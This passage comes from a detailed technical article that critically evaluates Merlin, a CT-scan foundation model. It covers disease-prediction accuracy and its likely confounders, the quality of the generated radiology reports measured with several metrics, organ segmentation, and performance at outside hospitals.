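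| Hypertension | 111 / 404 | 0.61 (0.57–0.65) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) |
| Ischemic heart disease | 69 / 518 | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.76 (0.72–0.79) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 136 / 504 | 0.54 (0.49–0.57) | 0.57 (0.54–0.61) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) |
| Osteoporosis | 68 / 527 | 0.60 (0.55–0.66) | 0.60 (0.55–0.66) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) | 0.68 (0.64–0.73) | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |
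| Average | – | 0.59 (0.57–0.61) | 0.64 (0.62–0.66) | 0.71 (0.70–0.73) | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) | 0.76 (0.74–0.77) |

Merlin averages 0.757, about 0.05 higher than the same network without prior medical training. The gain is largest for ischemic heart disease, at 0.08.

For diabetes, Merlin did no better than the simpler models. Networks that started from random weights scored 0.73 and 0.74 after training on just 80 patients who were later diagnosed. Whatever predicts diabetes in the scans must be easy to learn. Body size is an obvious candidate, since a network can detect how much of the image the patient fills without recognizing any organ.

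The team repeated the experiment with a tenth of the labels.

| Disease | Positive / negative training examples | Swin, random weights | ResNet152, random weights | ResNet152, photographs | ResNet152, photographs and codes | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 14 / 46 | 0.46 (0.40–0.50) | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.58 (0.53–0.63) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) |
| Diabetes | 9 / 46 | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |
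| Hypertension | 11 / 34 | 0.43 (0.39–0.48) | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.47 (0.42–0.51) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) |
| Ischemic heart disease | 9 / 49 | 0.53 (0.49–0.57) | 0.49 (0.45–0.54) | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.75 (0.71–0.78) | 0.70 (0.67–0.74) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 20 / 52 | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) | 0.58 (0.54–0.62) | 0.67 (0.64–0.71) | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) |
| Osteoporosis | 10 / 47 | 0.56 (0.51–0.61) | 0.50 (0.44–0.56) | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) | 0.62 (0.57–0.67) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) |
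| Average | – | 0.54 (0.52–0.55) | 0.56 (0.54–0.58) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.62 (0.60–0.64) | 0.71 (0.69–0.72) |

Blankemeier and colleagues emphasize this second experiment most. With a tenth of the labels, Merlin matched the average that the photograph-trained network reached with all of them. They conclude that a group with fewer than 25 positive cases could build a model that predicts future disease. That would be valuable for diseases with few known cases, but with so few labels, Merlin's lead over the photograph-trained network was only about 0.03.

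The second table's results also suggest that chance strongly affects the scores. Swin scored 0.43 for hypertension, which is worse than guessing, and its interval excludes 0.5. A network trained on only 11 positive scans can learn a pattern that happens to be reversed in the test set. The intervals don't account for the effect of which few scans were used for training.

The intervals look too narrow even as a measure of chance in the test set. If the 60/20/20 split held for each disease, the osteoporosis test had about 23 positive scans and 176 negative ones. A standard formula then gives an interval of about ±0.11 around Merlin's 0.80, but the published interval is ±0.04, which would require roughly eight times as many scans. Blankemeier and colleagues don't give the number of test scans for each disease, so the reason is unclear. Until they do, it would be unwise to rely much on differences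 between models on a single disease, and the averages are more reliable.

### Where NIH's 68% came from

NIH compared Merlin's 75% with 68% for the photograph-trained network, but the matching figure is 71%. NIH may have taken the 68% from the experiment with fewer labels, or it may have subtracted 7 from 75 because the Merlin paper describes the improvement as 7%. That 7% is a relative improvement, since 0.757 is about 7% higher than 0.71.

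### What 0.757 would mean for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people have not been diagnosed with a disease when they are scanned, and 100 of them are diagnosed with it within five years. Suppose also that Merlin's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example with diagnosis codes. The results then depend on the cut-off a hospital chooses.

| Cut-off | People flagged | Flagged and later diagnosed | False alarms | Later diagnosed but missed | Share of alarms that are right |
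|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the 100 highest scores | 100 | 32 | 68 | 68 | 32% |
| Equal error rates in both groups | 349 | 69 | 280 | 31 | 20% |
| Catch 90% of future cases | 645 | 90 | 555 | 10 | 14% |

With the first cut-off, the flagged people have about three times the average risk. That could justify a cheap, harmless follow-up such as a blood pressure check or blood test, but probably not a treatment with side effects. With the last cut-off, the hospital would call back almost two-thirds of the people it scanned.

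A model with an AUROC of 0.71 would catch 65 future cases at the second cut-off, with 313 false alarms. By this estimate, Merlin's medical training helps it find four more cases per 1,000 people and avoid 33 false alarms.

A hospital couldn't simply tell a patient the probability that Merlin gives. Between 11% and 22% of the training examples were positive, depending on the disease, so the model's probabilities will tend to be too high if the disease is rarer among the hospital's own patients. The model also gives one probability for the whole five years, with no indication of when the disease might appear.

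### What an abdominal scan can reveal

An abdominal scan quite plausibly contains information about future disease. Stanford Medicine's *Opportunistic CT*, a page about the group's research, lists several examples: fat around the organs, under the skin and within muscle; the amount of muscle; the mineral density of the lower spine; and calcium in the blood vessels. Radiologists rarely measure these because doctors order the scans for other reasons and measuring by hand takes too long.

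Some of the six diseases are directly linked to features visible on a CT scan. Osteoporosis is a loss of bone, and CT measures density, so it makes sense that Merlin predicts it best. Calcium in the wall of the aorta, the main artery, is a sign of the same process that narrows the heart's arteries. Fat around the organs tends to accompany diabetes and high blood pressure.

Opportunistic screening uses a scan to look for diseases unrelated to the reason it was taken, so the patient needs no extra radiation or appointment. Americans have about 20 million abdominal and pelvic CT scans a year, almost twice the number of scans that show the heart, according to *Opportunistic assessment of ischemic heart disease risk using abdominopelvic computed tomography* (Zambrano Chaves, Wentland and colleagues, 2023).

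These researchers, who include several of Merlin's authors, trained a network to predict ischemic heart disease from a single slice at the third lumbar vertebra, near the navel. To see which tissues mattered, they calculated how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each pixel, then compared each tissue's share of the total response with its share of the image. For five-year prediction, fat around the organs had twice the influence its area would suggest, muscle 1.75 times, and fat under the skin 1.5 times. The figure for the remaining tissues, which can include the liver, bone and calcium in the aorta, was 1.76 times.

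The empty background had less influence than its area would suggest, and most of that influence came from the part right next to the body. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues think the network may have used the patient's build. This fits the idea that body size explains the diabetes results, though the evidence comes from a different network and disease.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2024) announced a study in which automated measurements from health-screening scans, rather than scans of hospital patients, identified people at risk of type 2 diabetes. The study covered 32,166 Korean adults, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the measurements included fat, muscle, bone density, liver fat and calcium in the aorta. A doctor can check measurements of named tissues more easily than a single risk score from Merlin.

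### Prediction or late diagnosis?

A first diagnosis code shows when the hospital recorded a disease, which may have begun much earlier. Diabetes, hypertension, kidney disease and osteoporosis can go unnoticed for years. Some of Merlin's "progressors" must already have had the disease when they were scanned, so in those cases the model was detecting existing disease rather than predicting it.

Hospitals often fail to record even what a scan shows. In *Automated detection of underdiagnosed medical conditions via opportunistic imaging*, Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) looked for muscle loss, fatty liver and fluid in the abdomen on 2,674 inpatient scans, using both automated measurements and radiologists' reports. Only 0.5% of the scans that showed muscle loss had a matching diagnosis code, compared with 3.2% for fatty liver and 30.7% for fluid in the abdomen. None of the three is among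 Merlin's six diseases, but thin bones or calcium in the arteries could easily go unrecorded in the same way.

This could have a large effect on the score, because AUROC is an average over the positive patients. Suppose 30 of every 100 progressors already had the disease and Merlin ranked them with an AUROC of 0.95. The overall AUROC would then be 0.757 even if the AUROC for the other 70, who did not yet have the disease, were only about 0.67.

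The definition of a progressor makes this more likely because it sets no minimum time between the scan and the first diagnosis code. Taken literally, it includes a patient who gets a code two days after the scan, during the same hospital stay. The radiologist's report on the scan could even have prompted the diagnosis.

In the earlier heart disease study, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found 355 patients with a new diagnosis within one year of the scan and 440 within five. If the second group includes the first, as their definitions imply, about 80% of the "five-year" cases were diagnosed in the first year. Merlin's data come from the same hospital and nearly the same years, so the timing of diagnoses may be similar.

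Some first codes may not be new diagnoses. If a patient's family doctor has treated their high blood pressure for ten years, Stanford's records may not mention it until their second visit there. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring at least one visit in the year before the scan. Blankemeier and colleagues don't mention such a rule.

Detecting a disease that a patient already has is still useful, and a doctor can act on it right away, but it is different from predicting disease years before it begins. The team could test this stronger claim with its existing data by scoring only patients whose first diagnosis code came more than a year or two after the scan.

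### Would age or a standard risk score do as well?

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin only with other networks that read the same scans. As with the phenotypes, they didn't test how well age and sex alone would predict the six diseases, all of which become more common with age.

Ranking people by age alone would give an AUROC of 0.73 if those who get a disease were on average 15 years older than those who don't, and ages within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17 years. With a gap of 17 years, the AUROC would be 0.76, the same as Merlin's average. The real gaps may be smaller, but Merlin's score probably depends a good deal on signs of age in the scan.

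The risk of osteoporosis, the disease Merlin predicted best, also depends on sex. If 80% of the patients who got the diagnosis were women, compared with 55% of the others, sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.625. Adding age would raise that further, so Merlin's AUROC of 0.80 doesn't prove that the model measures bone density.

Doctors also have scores that estimate ten-year risk of heart disease from facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues compared two of them, the Framingham score and the Pooled Cohort Equations, with their own models, using 8,139 scans of people who came to Stanford's emergency department with abdominal pain. The five-year group included 1,747 of these scans.

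| Information used | One-year AUROC | Five-year AUROC | Five-year AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham score | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Muscle density and fat ratio from the slice | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations plus those two measurements | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Medical records | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Whole slice | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
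| Whole slice and medical records | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Whole slice, medical records and the two measurements | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Predictions from the slice alone had a slightly higher AUROC than the Pooled Cohort Equations over five years, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.25). Adding medical records made the difference statistically significant (P = 0.03). The risk scores were at some disadvantage because many patients had no recent cholesterol or blood pressure readings, so the researchers substituted median values.

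In the model that used only medical records, age had more influence than any other feature. The scan seems to add information that the records lack, so hospitals with both should use them together.

Merlin's AUROC for the same disease is 0.76, so reading the whole volume in 3D gave no obvious advantage over reading a single slice. But the patients differed, and the slice model had about five times as many positive examples for development, which may have made up for its simpler input. The slice model's interval, 0.71 to 0.83, is wider than Merlin's, even though its test set had about 88 positive scans and Merlin's probably had about 23.

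### Whose future the model learned to predict

The requirement for five years of records can also raise the share of positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop a disease at a steady rate over five years, and half of all patients leave the hospital's care after two and a half years. The 50 patients who stay and develop the disease count as progressors, as do the 25 who are diagnosed before they leave, for a total of 75. Only the 450 disease-free patients who stay count as healthy, so the share of positives rises from 10% to 14% (75 of 525).

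This effect is stronger in the heart disease study. Its 440 five-year cases are 25% of the scans in the five-year group but only about 5% of all 8,139 scans. The true five-year rate must lie between these figures, because many of the other patients weren't followed long enough to tell whether they developed heart disease within five years.

This selection could make prediction look easier than it is. A very frail patient who dies in the second year is counted as developing the disease if the hospital recorded it before death, and is excluded otherwise. Patients who die within five years are never used as healthy examples, so a model that detects frailty would score well even if it could not distinguish between diseases.

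Most people in Stanford's data were inpatients or emergency patients, so although NIH calls the patients healthy, they were probably sicker than the people a screening program would target. The team didn't run the five-year test at any of the outside hospitals.

Blankemeier and colleagues see the result mainly as a starting point. They argue that hospitals already have the scans, that Merlin could help researchers find new signs of early disease, and that five years leaves enough time to test treatments in future studies. The evidence supports that modest case. It doesn't yet show that Merlin would give a doctor any information beyond what the patient's age, blood pressure and a routine blood test already provide.

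### Penn Medicine's Percival

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has since built Percival, a model with similar aims. It announced the model on 16 October 2026, along with a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes training on roughly 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients, which is 26 times as many scans as Merlin had but fewer than five times as many patients. Percival had about eight scans per patient on average, compared with 1.4 for Merlin, so it may have had more chance to learn how bodies change over time.

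The patients belong to the Penn Medicine BioBank, a research collection built up over two decades. The researchers linked the scans to laboratory values as well as to later illness. The laboratory values could help with the problem of late diagnosis, because a blood test from around the time of the scan can show that a patient's kidneys were already failing, even if nobody had recorded a diagnosis code.

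According to Penn Medicine, Percival detected traces of chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in scans, and can help anticipate serious heart and liver complications. Charles Kahn, a radiologist and co-author, says many patients already have substantial heart or metabolic disease by the time they see a specialist. He hopes routine scans will let doctors recognize it earlier, which is closer to detecting existing disease than to forecasting it.

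The announcement gives no accuracy figures for Percival, so it provides no basis for comparison with Merlin's 0.757. It says Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia "much more reliably" than TotalSegmentator, which it calls a similar AI model. But TotalSegmentator's developers designed it to outline organs and bones, not to diagnose disease, so outperforming it at diagnosis is weak evidence that Percival is accurate.

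Percival's code is public, and its developers hope to begin testing it early in 2027 with a view to regular clinical use.

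## Adapting Merlin to write reports and outline organs

Merlin's image encoder can't write reports or outline organs by itself, so for each task the Stanford team connected it to a second network and trained the combination on examples.

### How the scan reaches the language model

To generate reports, Merlin feeds a language model the encoder's last grid of features (7 × 7 × 10 positions), which keeps a rough record of where things are in the body. The language model represents each text token as 4,096 numbers, so a linear adapter (a single layer of weights) first converts the 2,048 numbers at each position into 4,096. The scan then enters the language model as 490 extra tokens in front of the text.

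The language model is RadLlama-7B, a version of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters and extra training on radiology reports and clinical notes. Blankemeier and colleagues trained the adapter and tuned 5% of the language model's parameters with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

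W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 100 columns and A has 100 rows, together they hold 819,200, about 5% as many. Training only A and B saves memory and preserves most of the model's existing language ability.

The system writes the report one organ system at a time. For each section, the language model receives the scan's tokens and an instruction to write about one organ system, such as the spleen. This keeps each section short, but the sections can contradict one another because the model writes each one without the others as input.

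*NV-Reason-CT* points out another weakness. Merlin's language model receives the 490 positions as a flat sequence, without coordinates to show which ones are neighbors in the body. The features may still carry some location information. NV-Reason-CT gives its own language model the coordinates of every position.

### Scores against RadFM

The team compared Merlin's reports with the radiologists' using four metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words, usually up to four words long, the two texts share. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of words. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so a synonym can count as a partial match.

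To calculate RadGraph-F1, a program extracts body parts and observations from the two reports and computes the F1 score of their overlap. *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, 2025) describes the labels behind this method and extends them to abdominal CT reports. The labels mark each observation as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain, and link related terms, such as an effusion and its location.

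If the radiologist writes "no pleural effusion" and the model writes "small pleural effusion", the texts share one of their two word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.5 even though their meanings conflict. RadGraph-F1 gives no credit for "effusion", because one report describes the effusion as absent and the other as present.

The baseline was RadFM, a general radiology model trained on many kinds of 2D and 3D images.

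| Section | RadFM, RadGraph-F1 | Merlin, RadGraph-F1 | Merlin, ROUGE-2 | Merlin, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal glands | 0.106 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.030 |
| Spleen | 0.283 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.002 |
| Pancreas | 0.091 | 0.748 | 0.700 | 0.001 |
| Gallbladder | 0.152 | 0.721 | 0.632 | 0.006 |
| Blood vessels | 0.006 | 0.548 | 0.485 | 0.026 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.031 | 0.542 | 0.601 | 0.023 |
| Pelvic organs | 0.036 | 0.432 | 0.358 | 0.233 |
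| Kidneys and ureters | 0.091 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.269 |
| Liver and bile ducts | 0.080 | 0.380 | 0.389 | 0.269 |
| Abdominal cavity | 0.050 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.206 |
| Base of the chest | 0.020 | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.019 |
| Bones and muscles | 0.008 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.046 |
| Stomach and bowel | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.013 |
| Full report | 0.008 | 0.293 | 0.262 | 0.102 |

Merlin's RadGraph-F1 for the full report is 0.293, compared with 0.008 for RadFM. Both figures are the same as those for bones and muscles, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

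Merlin's win over RadFM proves little because RadFM scored close to zero. Merlin's language model had also learned the headings and stock phrases of Stanford's reports during training, and RadFM had not. A more informative baseline would be another model trained on the same reports, or a fixed report that lists every organ as normal.

The fixed text would do well on the sections at the top of the table. Suppose 80% of the spleen entries are just "normal". A program that always writes "normal" would match those entries perfectly and score about 0.80 without using the scans. Merlin scored 0.805 on the spleen. Its scores are much lower for the bowel and the base of the chest, where radiologists have more to describe.

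Very short entries probably also explain the strange BLEU scores. An entry with only the word "normal" contains no sequence of four words, so even a perfect copy can score near zero.

### Three reports checked phrase by phrase

Blankemeier and colleagues also marked individual phrases in three of Merlin's reports as correct, mischaracterized, false or missing.

In the first report, Merlin correctly described a thickened uterine lining but missed gallstones that were visible on the scan and mentioned in the radiologist's report.

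The second patient had undergone a Whipple procedure, but the radiologist left the pancreas entry as "normal". Merlin described the operation in that section, so a metric that treats the radiologist's report as the truth would penalize Merlin for a correct description. But Merlin reported an effusion around the right lung only, while the radiologist found small ones on both sides.

The same report contains a more serious error, which the paper's list of takeaways leaves out. Merlin wrote that the uterus and ovaries were "surgically absent", but the radiologist had described a fibroid in the uterus. Merlin also cited specific images for some fluid collections, such as "4/107" (series 4, image 107). These numbers can't have come from its input, which is a single resampled block of voxels without the original series and image numbers. It must have learned to imitate such references from the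 training reports.

The third report is 274 words long, compared with the radiologist's 154, and it contradicts itself. It describes a cyst in the left kidney in one section and no kidney lesions in another. It describes the gallbladder as surgically removed, then as normal. A section headed "pelvis" covers the liver and spleen, then ends mid-sentence while describing the pancreas. Merlin also reported mild diverticulitis, an inflammation of the colon, but the radiologist found the bowel normal.

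Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that Merlin puts findings under the right headings but tends to report too few abnormalities. They call the work an early demonstration and leave improving the adapter and language model to future work.

### Newer report writers and better metrics

Raidium, a French company, built a report writer on its own CT model, *Jolia*, and tested it on 5,125 scans from the Merlin test set. The team kept Jolia's encoder unchanged and trained an adapter and a newer language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The language model receives the whole scan as a single token instead of 490. Like Merlin, it writes each section of the report separately.

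The table compares Jolia with Merlin and MedGemma-1.5, a general medical model from Google. Raidium calculated the scores with *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating radiology text. GREEN and CRIMSON use language models to look for clinical errors. CRIMSON runs from −1 to 1, and a report that calls everything normal scores 0. The last column comes from a separate study, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026). It shows how closely each metric's ranking of reports agrees with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

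| Metric | MedGemma-1.5 | Merlin | Jolia | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.124 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.361 | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.032 | 0.237 | 0.317 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.038 | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | −0.526 | −0.138 | −0.194 | 0.35 |

Jolia's RadGraph-F1 is a third higher than Merlin's. But Merlin does better on CRIMSON, the metric in the table that agrees best with radiologists, though all three models score below zero on it. MedGemma has the highest BLEU score even though its reports share almost no clinical content with the radiologists' reports. Merlin's RadGraph-F1 is lower here than the 0.293 its developers reported, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

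Raidium shared Jolia's reports after Jonathan requested them in *Request for Merlin test-set report-generation and evaluation script*, so other groups can score them too.

To measure agreement, Corbière and colleagues used 100 chest and abdominal CT reports from several US centers. A language model wrote three altered versions of each report with up to seven deliberate errors, and two radiologists independently checked every version against the original. Together they logged 1,582 errors, 29% of them clinically significant, according to the dataset's page, *MetricEval-BodyCT*. Even the two radiologists agreed only moderately (0.40 on the same scale) on how many significant errors a report had.

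BLEU, BERTScore and ROUGE-L therefore reflect significant errors almost not at all in this test, and RadGraph-F1 reflects them only a little. The altered versions were fairly similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank, and simple metrics may still separate a very bad model from a decent one. On one set of chest X-ray reports, the same four metrics had agreement between 0.35 and 0.57. On another, their agreement was again close to zero.

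### Fewer errors from a blank page

Corbière and colleagues developed RadMatch to count errors directly. A language model splits both reports into individual findings, matches them, and grades each difference by whether it could affect the patient's care. RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists was 0.45, about the same as the radiologists' agreement with each other.

They then scored reports for the public Merlin test set. For comparison, they included an empty report and a template with only normal findings that was the same for every patient.

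| Report | Significant findings missed or contradicted | Unsupported significant claims | Total errors per report | Significant findings reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 | 1.0% |
| nnFoundation with a language model | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 | 24.5% |
| Empty report | 5.40 | 0.00 | 5.40 | 0% |
| Jolia | 4.79 | 0.97 | 5.76 | 11.3% |
| NV-Reason-CT | 4.90 | 0.90 | 5.80 | 9.2% |
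| Merlin | 4.98 | 1.52 | 6.50 | 7.8% |
| RadFM | 5.38 | 1.53 | 6.90 | 0.4% |

By this count, a report from Merlin has about one more error than a blank report would, because Merlin adds more false findings than it gets right. It correctly reports about 8% of the significant findings. On AMOS-MM, another set of abdominal scans, it reported only 1.5% of the significant findings. The version of NV-Reason-CT in this test made fewer errors than Merlin, even though it had not trained on Merlin's data.

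In over 90% of its false claims, Merlin reports that an organ has been surgically removed. It reported a hysterectomy for 84% of all scans, and for 86% of those where the radiologist described a prostate, so the "surgically absent" uterus in the annotated example was probably part of a pattern. Without its false claims about removed organs, Merlin would make about 5.1 errors per report, slightly fewer than the template. But filtering out every mention of a removed organ would also delete correct statements, such as those about missing gallbladders.

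These results seem to conflict with the view of Blankemeier and colleagues that when Merlin reports a finding, that finding or a related one usually exists. RadMatch counted only about 20% of the significant findings in Merlin's reports as supported. Part of the gap may come from RadMatch's stricter standard, which doesn't accept a related finding as a match and counts a claim as false if the radiologist didn't mention it.

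RadMatch also tends to overrate the severity of errors. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on abdominal scans, they confirmed 43 of the 61 errors it had labeled significant, so the true totals are probably lower than those in the table. Most of RadMatch's developers work at Raidium and have an interest in how their own model, Jolia, compares with Merlin, although Jolia also did worse than the template.

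A draft with errors could still save time if the errors are easy to correct. In a preliminary study of the model *NV-Reason-CT* by its developers, the average reported time for reading a scan and writing the report was 50% lower when radiologists used it. Nobody has published such a study of Merlin's drafts.

Newer systems generate reports differently. The model in *ORGANIC3D* (2026), trained on chest scans and the Merlin dataset, lists its findings before it writes the report. That could reduce contradictions between sections, since the findings are already set. Astra keeps Merlin's encoder but adds reinforcement learning and uses 90,678 scans with reports.

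### Adding a decoder to outline organs

Outlining organs, or segmentation, means deciding which organ, if any, each voxel belongs to. The encoder's last grid is too coarse for this, since each position covers a cube nearly 5 cm wide. The team therefore added a decoder to restore the resolution. Each of its blocks doubles the size of the grid in each direction and then refines it with two convolutions. Going from 7 positions back to 224 voxels across the body takes five doublings.

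Doubling the grid can't restore details that the encoder has discarded, such as the exact edge of the bladder. To recover them, skip connections copy features from the encoder's earlier, finer layers to the matching stage of the decoder. This arrangement is called a U-Net.

Blankemeier and colleagues took 401 scans from TotalSegmentator, a public collection with organ outlines, and used 293 for training, 74 for validation and 34 for testing. The 20 structures range from large organs such as the liver to small ones such as the prostate.

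The team trained every model for 1,000 epochs within nnU-Net, a widely used framework that standardizes how scans are prepared and segmentation models are trained. They compared Merlin mainly with nnU-Net's own network. They also tested Swin UNETR, a transformer, and versions of Merlin's network that started from random weights or from weights learned on photographs.

The framework's default settings alter the training images, including by flipping and rotating them. Altering images had made Merlin worse at recognizing findings from text, but for organ outlining, the same flips and rotations can be applied to the outlines, so an altered image still matches its label.

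### When pretraining helps with outlines

With a tenth of the training scans (about 29), Merlin's average Dice score was 4.7% higher than that of nnU-Net's own network, and Merlin did better on 12 of the 20 structures. The largest gain was 41% for the prostate, which strongly affects the average. For example, a rise in the prostate's score from 0.50 to 0.705 would alone add about 0.01 to the average over 20 structures. The prostate result also depends on very few patients, since only men have a prostate and some scans don't reach the pelvis.

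The paper shows three slices from one patient as an example. nnU-Net's network made mistakes in all three, including missing part of the colon, while Merlin made mistakes in two. Both outlined the bladder incorrectly in one slice.

With all 293 training scans, nnU-Net's network was ahead by about 0.006, too small a difference to matter much with 34 test scans. With the same training set, Merlin's starting weights did better than random weights or weights learned from photographs, but the three versions differed by only about 0.01. Swin UNETR scored about 6% lower than the convolutional networks.

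Blankemeier and colleagues offer two reasons why nnU-Net's network caught up with Merlin. It has far fewer layers than Merlin's 152, so it may be less prone to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training scans. The framework's settings, including the size of the region the network examines at once, were also designed for that network. The second reason seems stronger, because overfitting is usually worst with few training scans, and Merlin did better under those conditions. However, Merlin's earlier training may have protected it from overfitting.

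Merlin's original training may also be poorly suited to outlining organs. A report can mention an enlarged spleen without describing exactly where its edge runs, so the training put little pressure on the encoder to preserve precise shapes. The decoder had no earlier training. Blankemeier and colleagues note that some other methods train a model to rebuild hidden parts of a scan, which prepares both the encoder and the decoder. They say this helps with segmentation but may make the features less useful for recognizing disease.

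A group with about 30 outlined scans of a new structure has good reason to try Merlin's weights. With about 300, nnU-Net's own network is simpler and works at least as well. The team tested nothing in between, and it drew only one random sample of 29 scans, so the number of scans at which Merlin's advantage disappears is unknown. The test also covered only normal anatomy that existing software can already outline. Pretraining would be more valuable for structures such as rare tumors, where experts have outlined few examples, but the team didn't test Merlin on those.

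## Testing Merlin at other hospitals and on chest scans

A model that works at one hospital can fail at another because the scanners, patients or reports differ, a problem called distribution shift. To see how much this affects Merlin, the Stanford team tested it on 44,098 scans from three outside sites, 37,855 of the abdomen and 6,243 of the chest.

### The three sites

| | Stanford test set | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
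|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | – | Another state | Same state | Same state |
| Abdominal scans | 5,137 | 6,997 | 25,986 | 4,872 |
| Chest scans for testing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,243 |
| Average age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Main scanner makers | GE 61%, Siemens 39% | GE 99.6% | Canon 96% | GE 92% |
| Slices thicker than 3 mm | 0.1% | 98% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Tube voltage of 120 kV | 57% | 60% | 95% | 92% |
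| Source of labels | Phrase matching, checked by hand | Phrase matching | Phrase matching | Language model |

The scanner details are for abdominal scans. The paper doesn't name the hospitals, but researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison helped run Merlin on the scans from site 1, and researchers from Berkeley helped at site 3.

NIH's figure of more than 50,000 abdominal scans from four hospitals is too high. Even with Stanford's test set and the chest scans included, the total is 49,235. Blankemeier and colleagues also say they used over 100,000 external scans, but that figure includes 57,468 chest scans they used to train classifiers.

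At sites 1 and 2, the team searched the reports for the same phrases it had used at Stanford. At site 3, it used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to produce labels from the findings sections. Blankemeier and colleagues don't mention checking any of the outside labels by hand.

### Recognizing findings from text

The team ran the zero-shot test of 30 abdominal findings at all three sites, with no further training. It compared Merlin with the 2D models it had fine-tuned on Merlin's training data. The best 2D model at every site was one that combined slices.

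| Site | Merlin's F1 | Next best model | Merlin's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.741 | OpenCLIP | 17.2% |
| Site 1 | 0.647 | BioMedCLIP | 34.4% |
| Site 2 | – | ResNetCLIP | 15.7% |
| Site 3 | – | ResNetCLIP | 8.9% |

The paper's text gives Merlin's lead at sites 2 and 3, but its F1 scores there appear only in charts. The lead is a poor measure of Merlin's own performance because it also depends on how badly the competing model did. Merlin's lead was largest at site 1, even though its own score fell by about 13% there, because the slice-combining models' scores fell by about 25%.

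Blankemeier and colleagues say that every model they compared with Merlin did worse than random chance at site 1. They seem to mean guessing by coin toss, which gives an F1 of 0.5 when half the scans are positive. Merlin's 34.4% lead over BioMedCLIP implies that BioMedCLIP's F1 was about 0.48, just below 0.5.

But always answering "present" would score 0.667 on such a test, and Merlin's 0.647 is below that too, though its 95% interval, from 0.607 to 0.678, includes 0.667. For a single finding, a model with an F1 of 0.647 could get anywhere from 48% to 74% of its answers right, so we can't tell from the average F1 whether Merlin did much better at site 1 than guessing.

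A low F1 doesn't show that the rival models were useless, because all these models use a fixed cut-off and a shift in their scores can sharply lower F1. Suppose that at Stanford, scans with a finding score on average 0.02 above the cut-off and scans without it score 0.02 below. If another hospital's images lower every score by 0.03, the average scan with the finding scores 0.01 below the cut-off, and the model misses most cases. Its F1 drops, but its AUROC doesn't change because it still ranks the scans in the same order. A hospital could fix this by moving the cut-off, whereas a model that ranks scans at random needs retraining.

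The team credits Merlin's lead at site 1 to its 3D image encoder, saying that all the models had the same training and text encoder. But according to the paper's methods section, only ResNetCLIP shared Merlin's text encoder, and the slice-combining models had much shorter training.

### Thick slices and free-form reports at site 1

Nearly all the scans from site 1 have slices thicker than 3 mm. Merlin resamples every scan to 3 mm, which discards some detail from Stanford's thinner slices. With thicker slices, it fills in values between them but can't recover detail the scanner averaged away. For example, a flat lesion 2.5 mm thick and 40 Hounsfield units darker than its surroundings looks only 20 units darker in a 5 mm slice.

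*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of this effect on a different model, which detects lung nodules. Adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose made little difference to the model's performance, but thickening the slices to 5 mm clearly worsened it. The noise brightens some voxels and darkens others, so shapes remain visible, while thick slices blur a small nodule into the lung around it.

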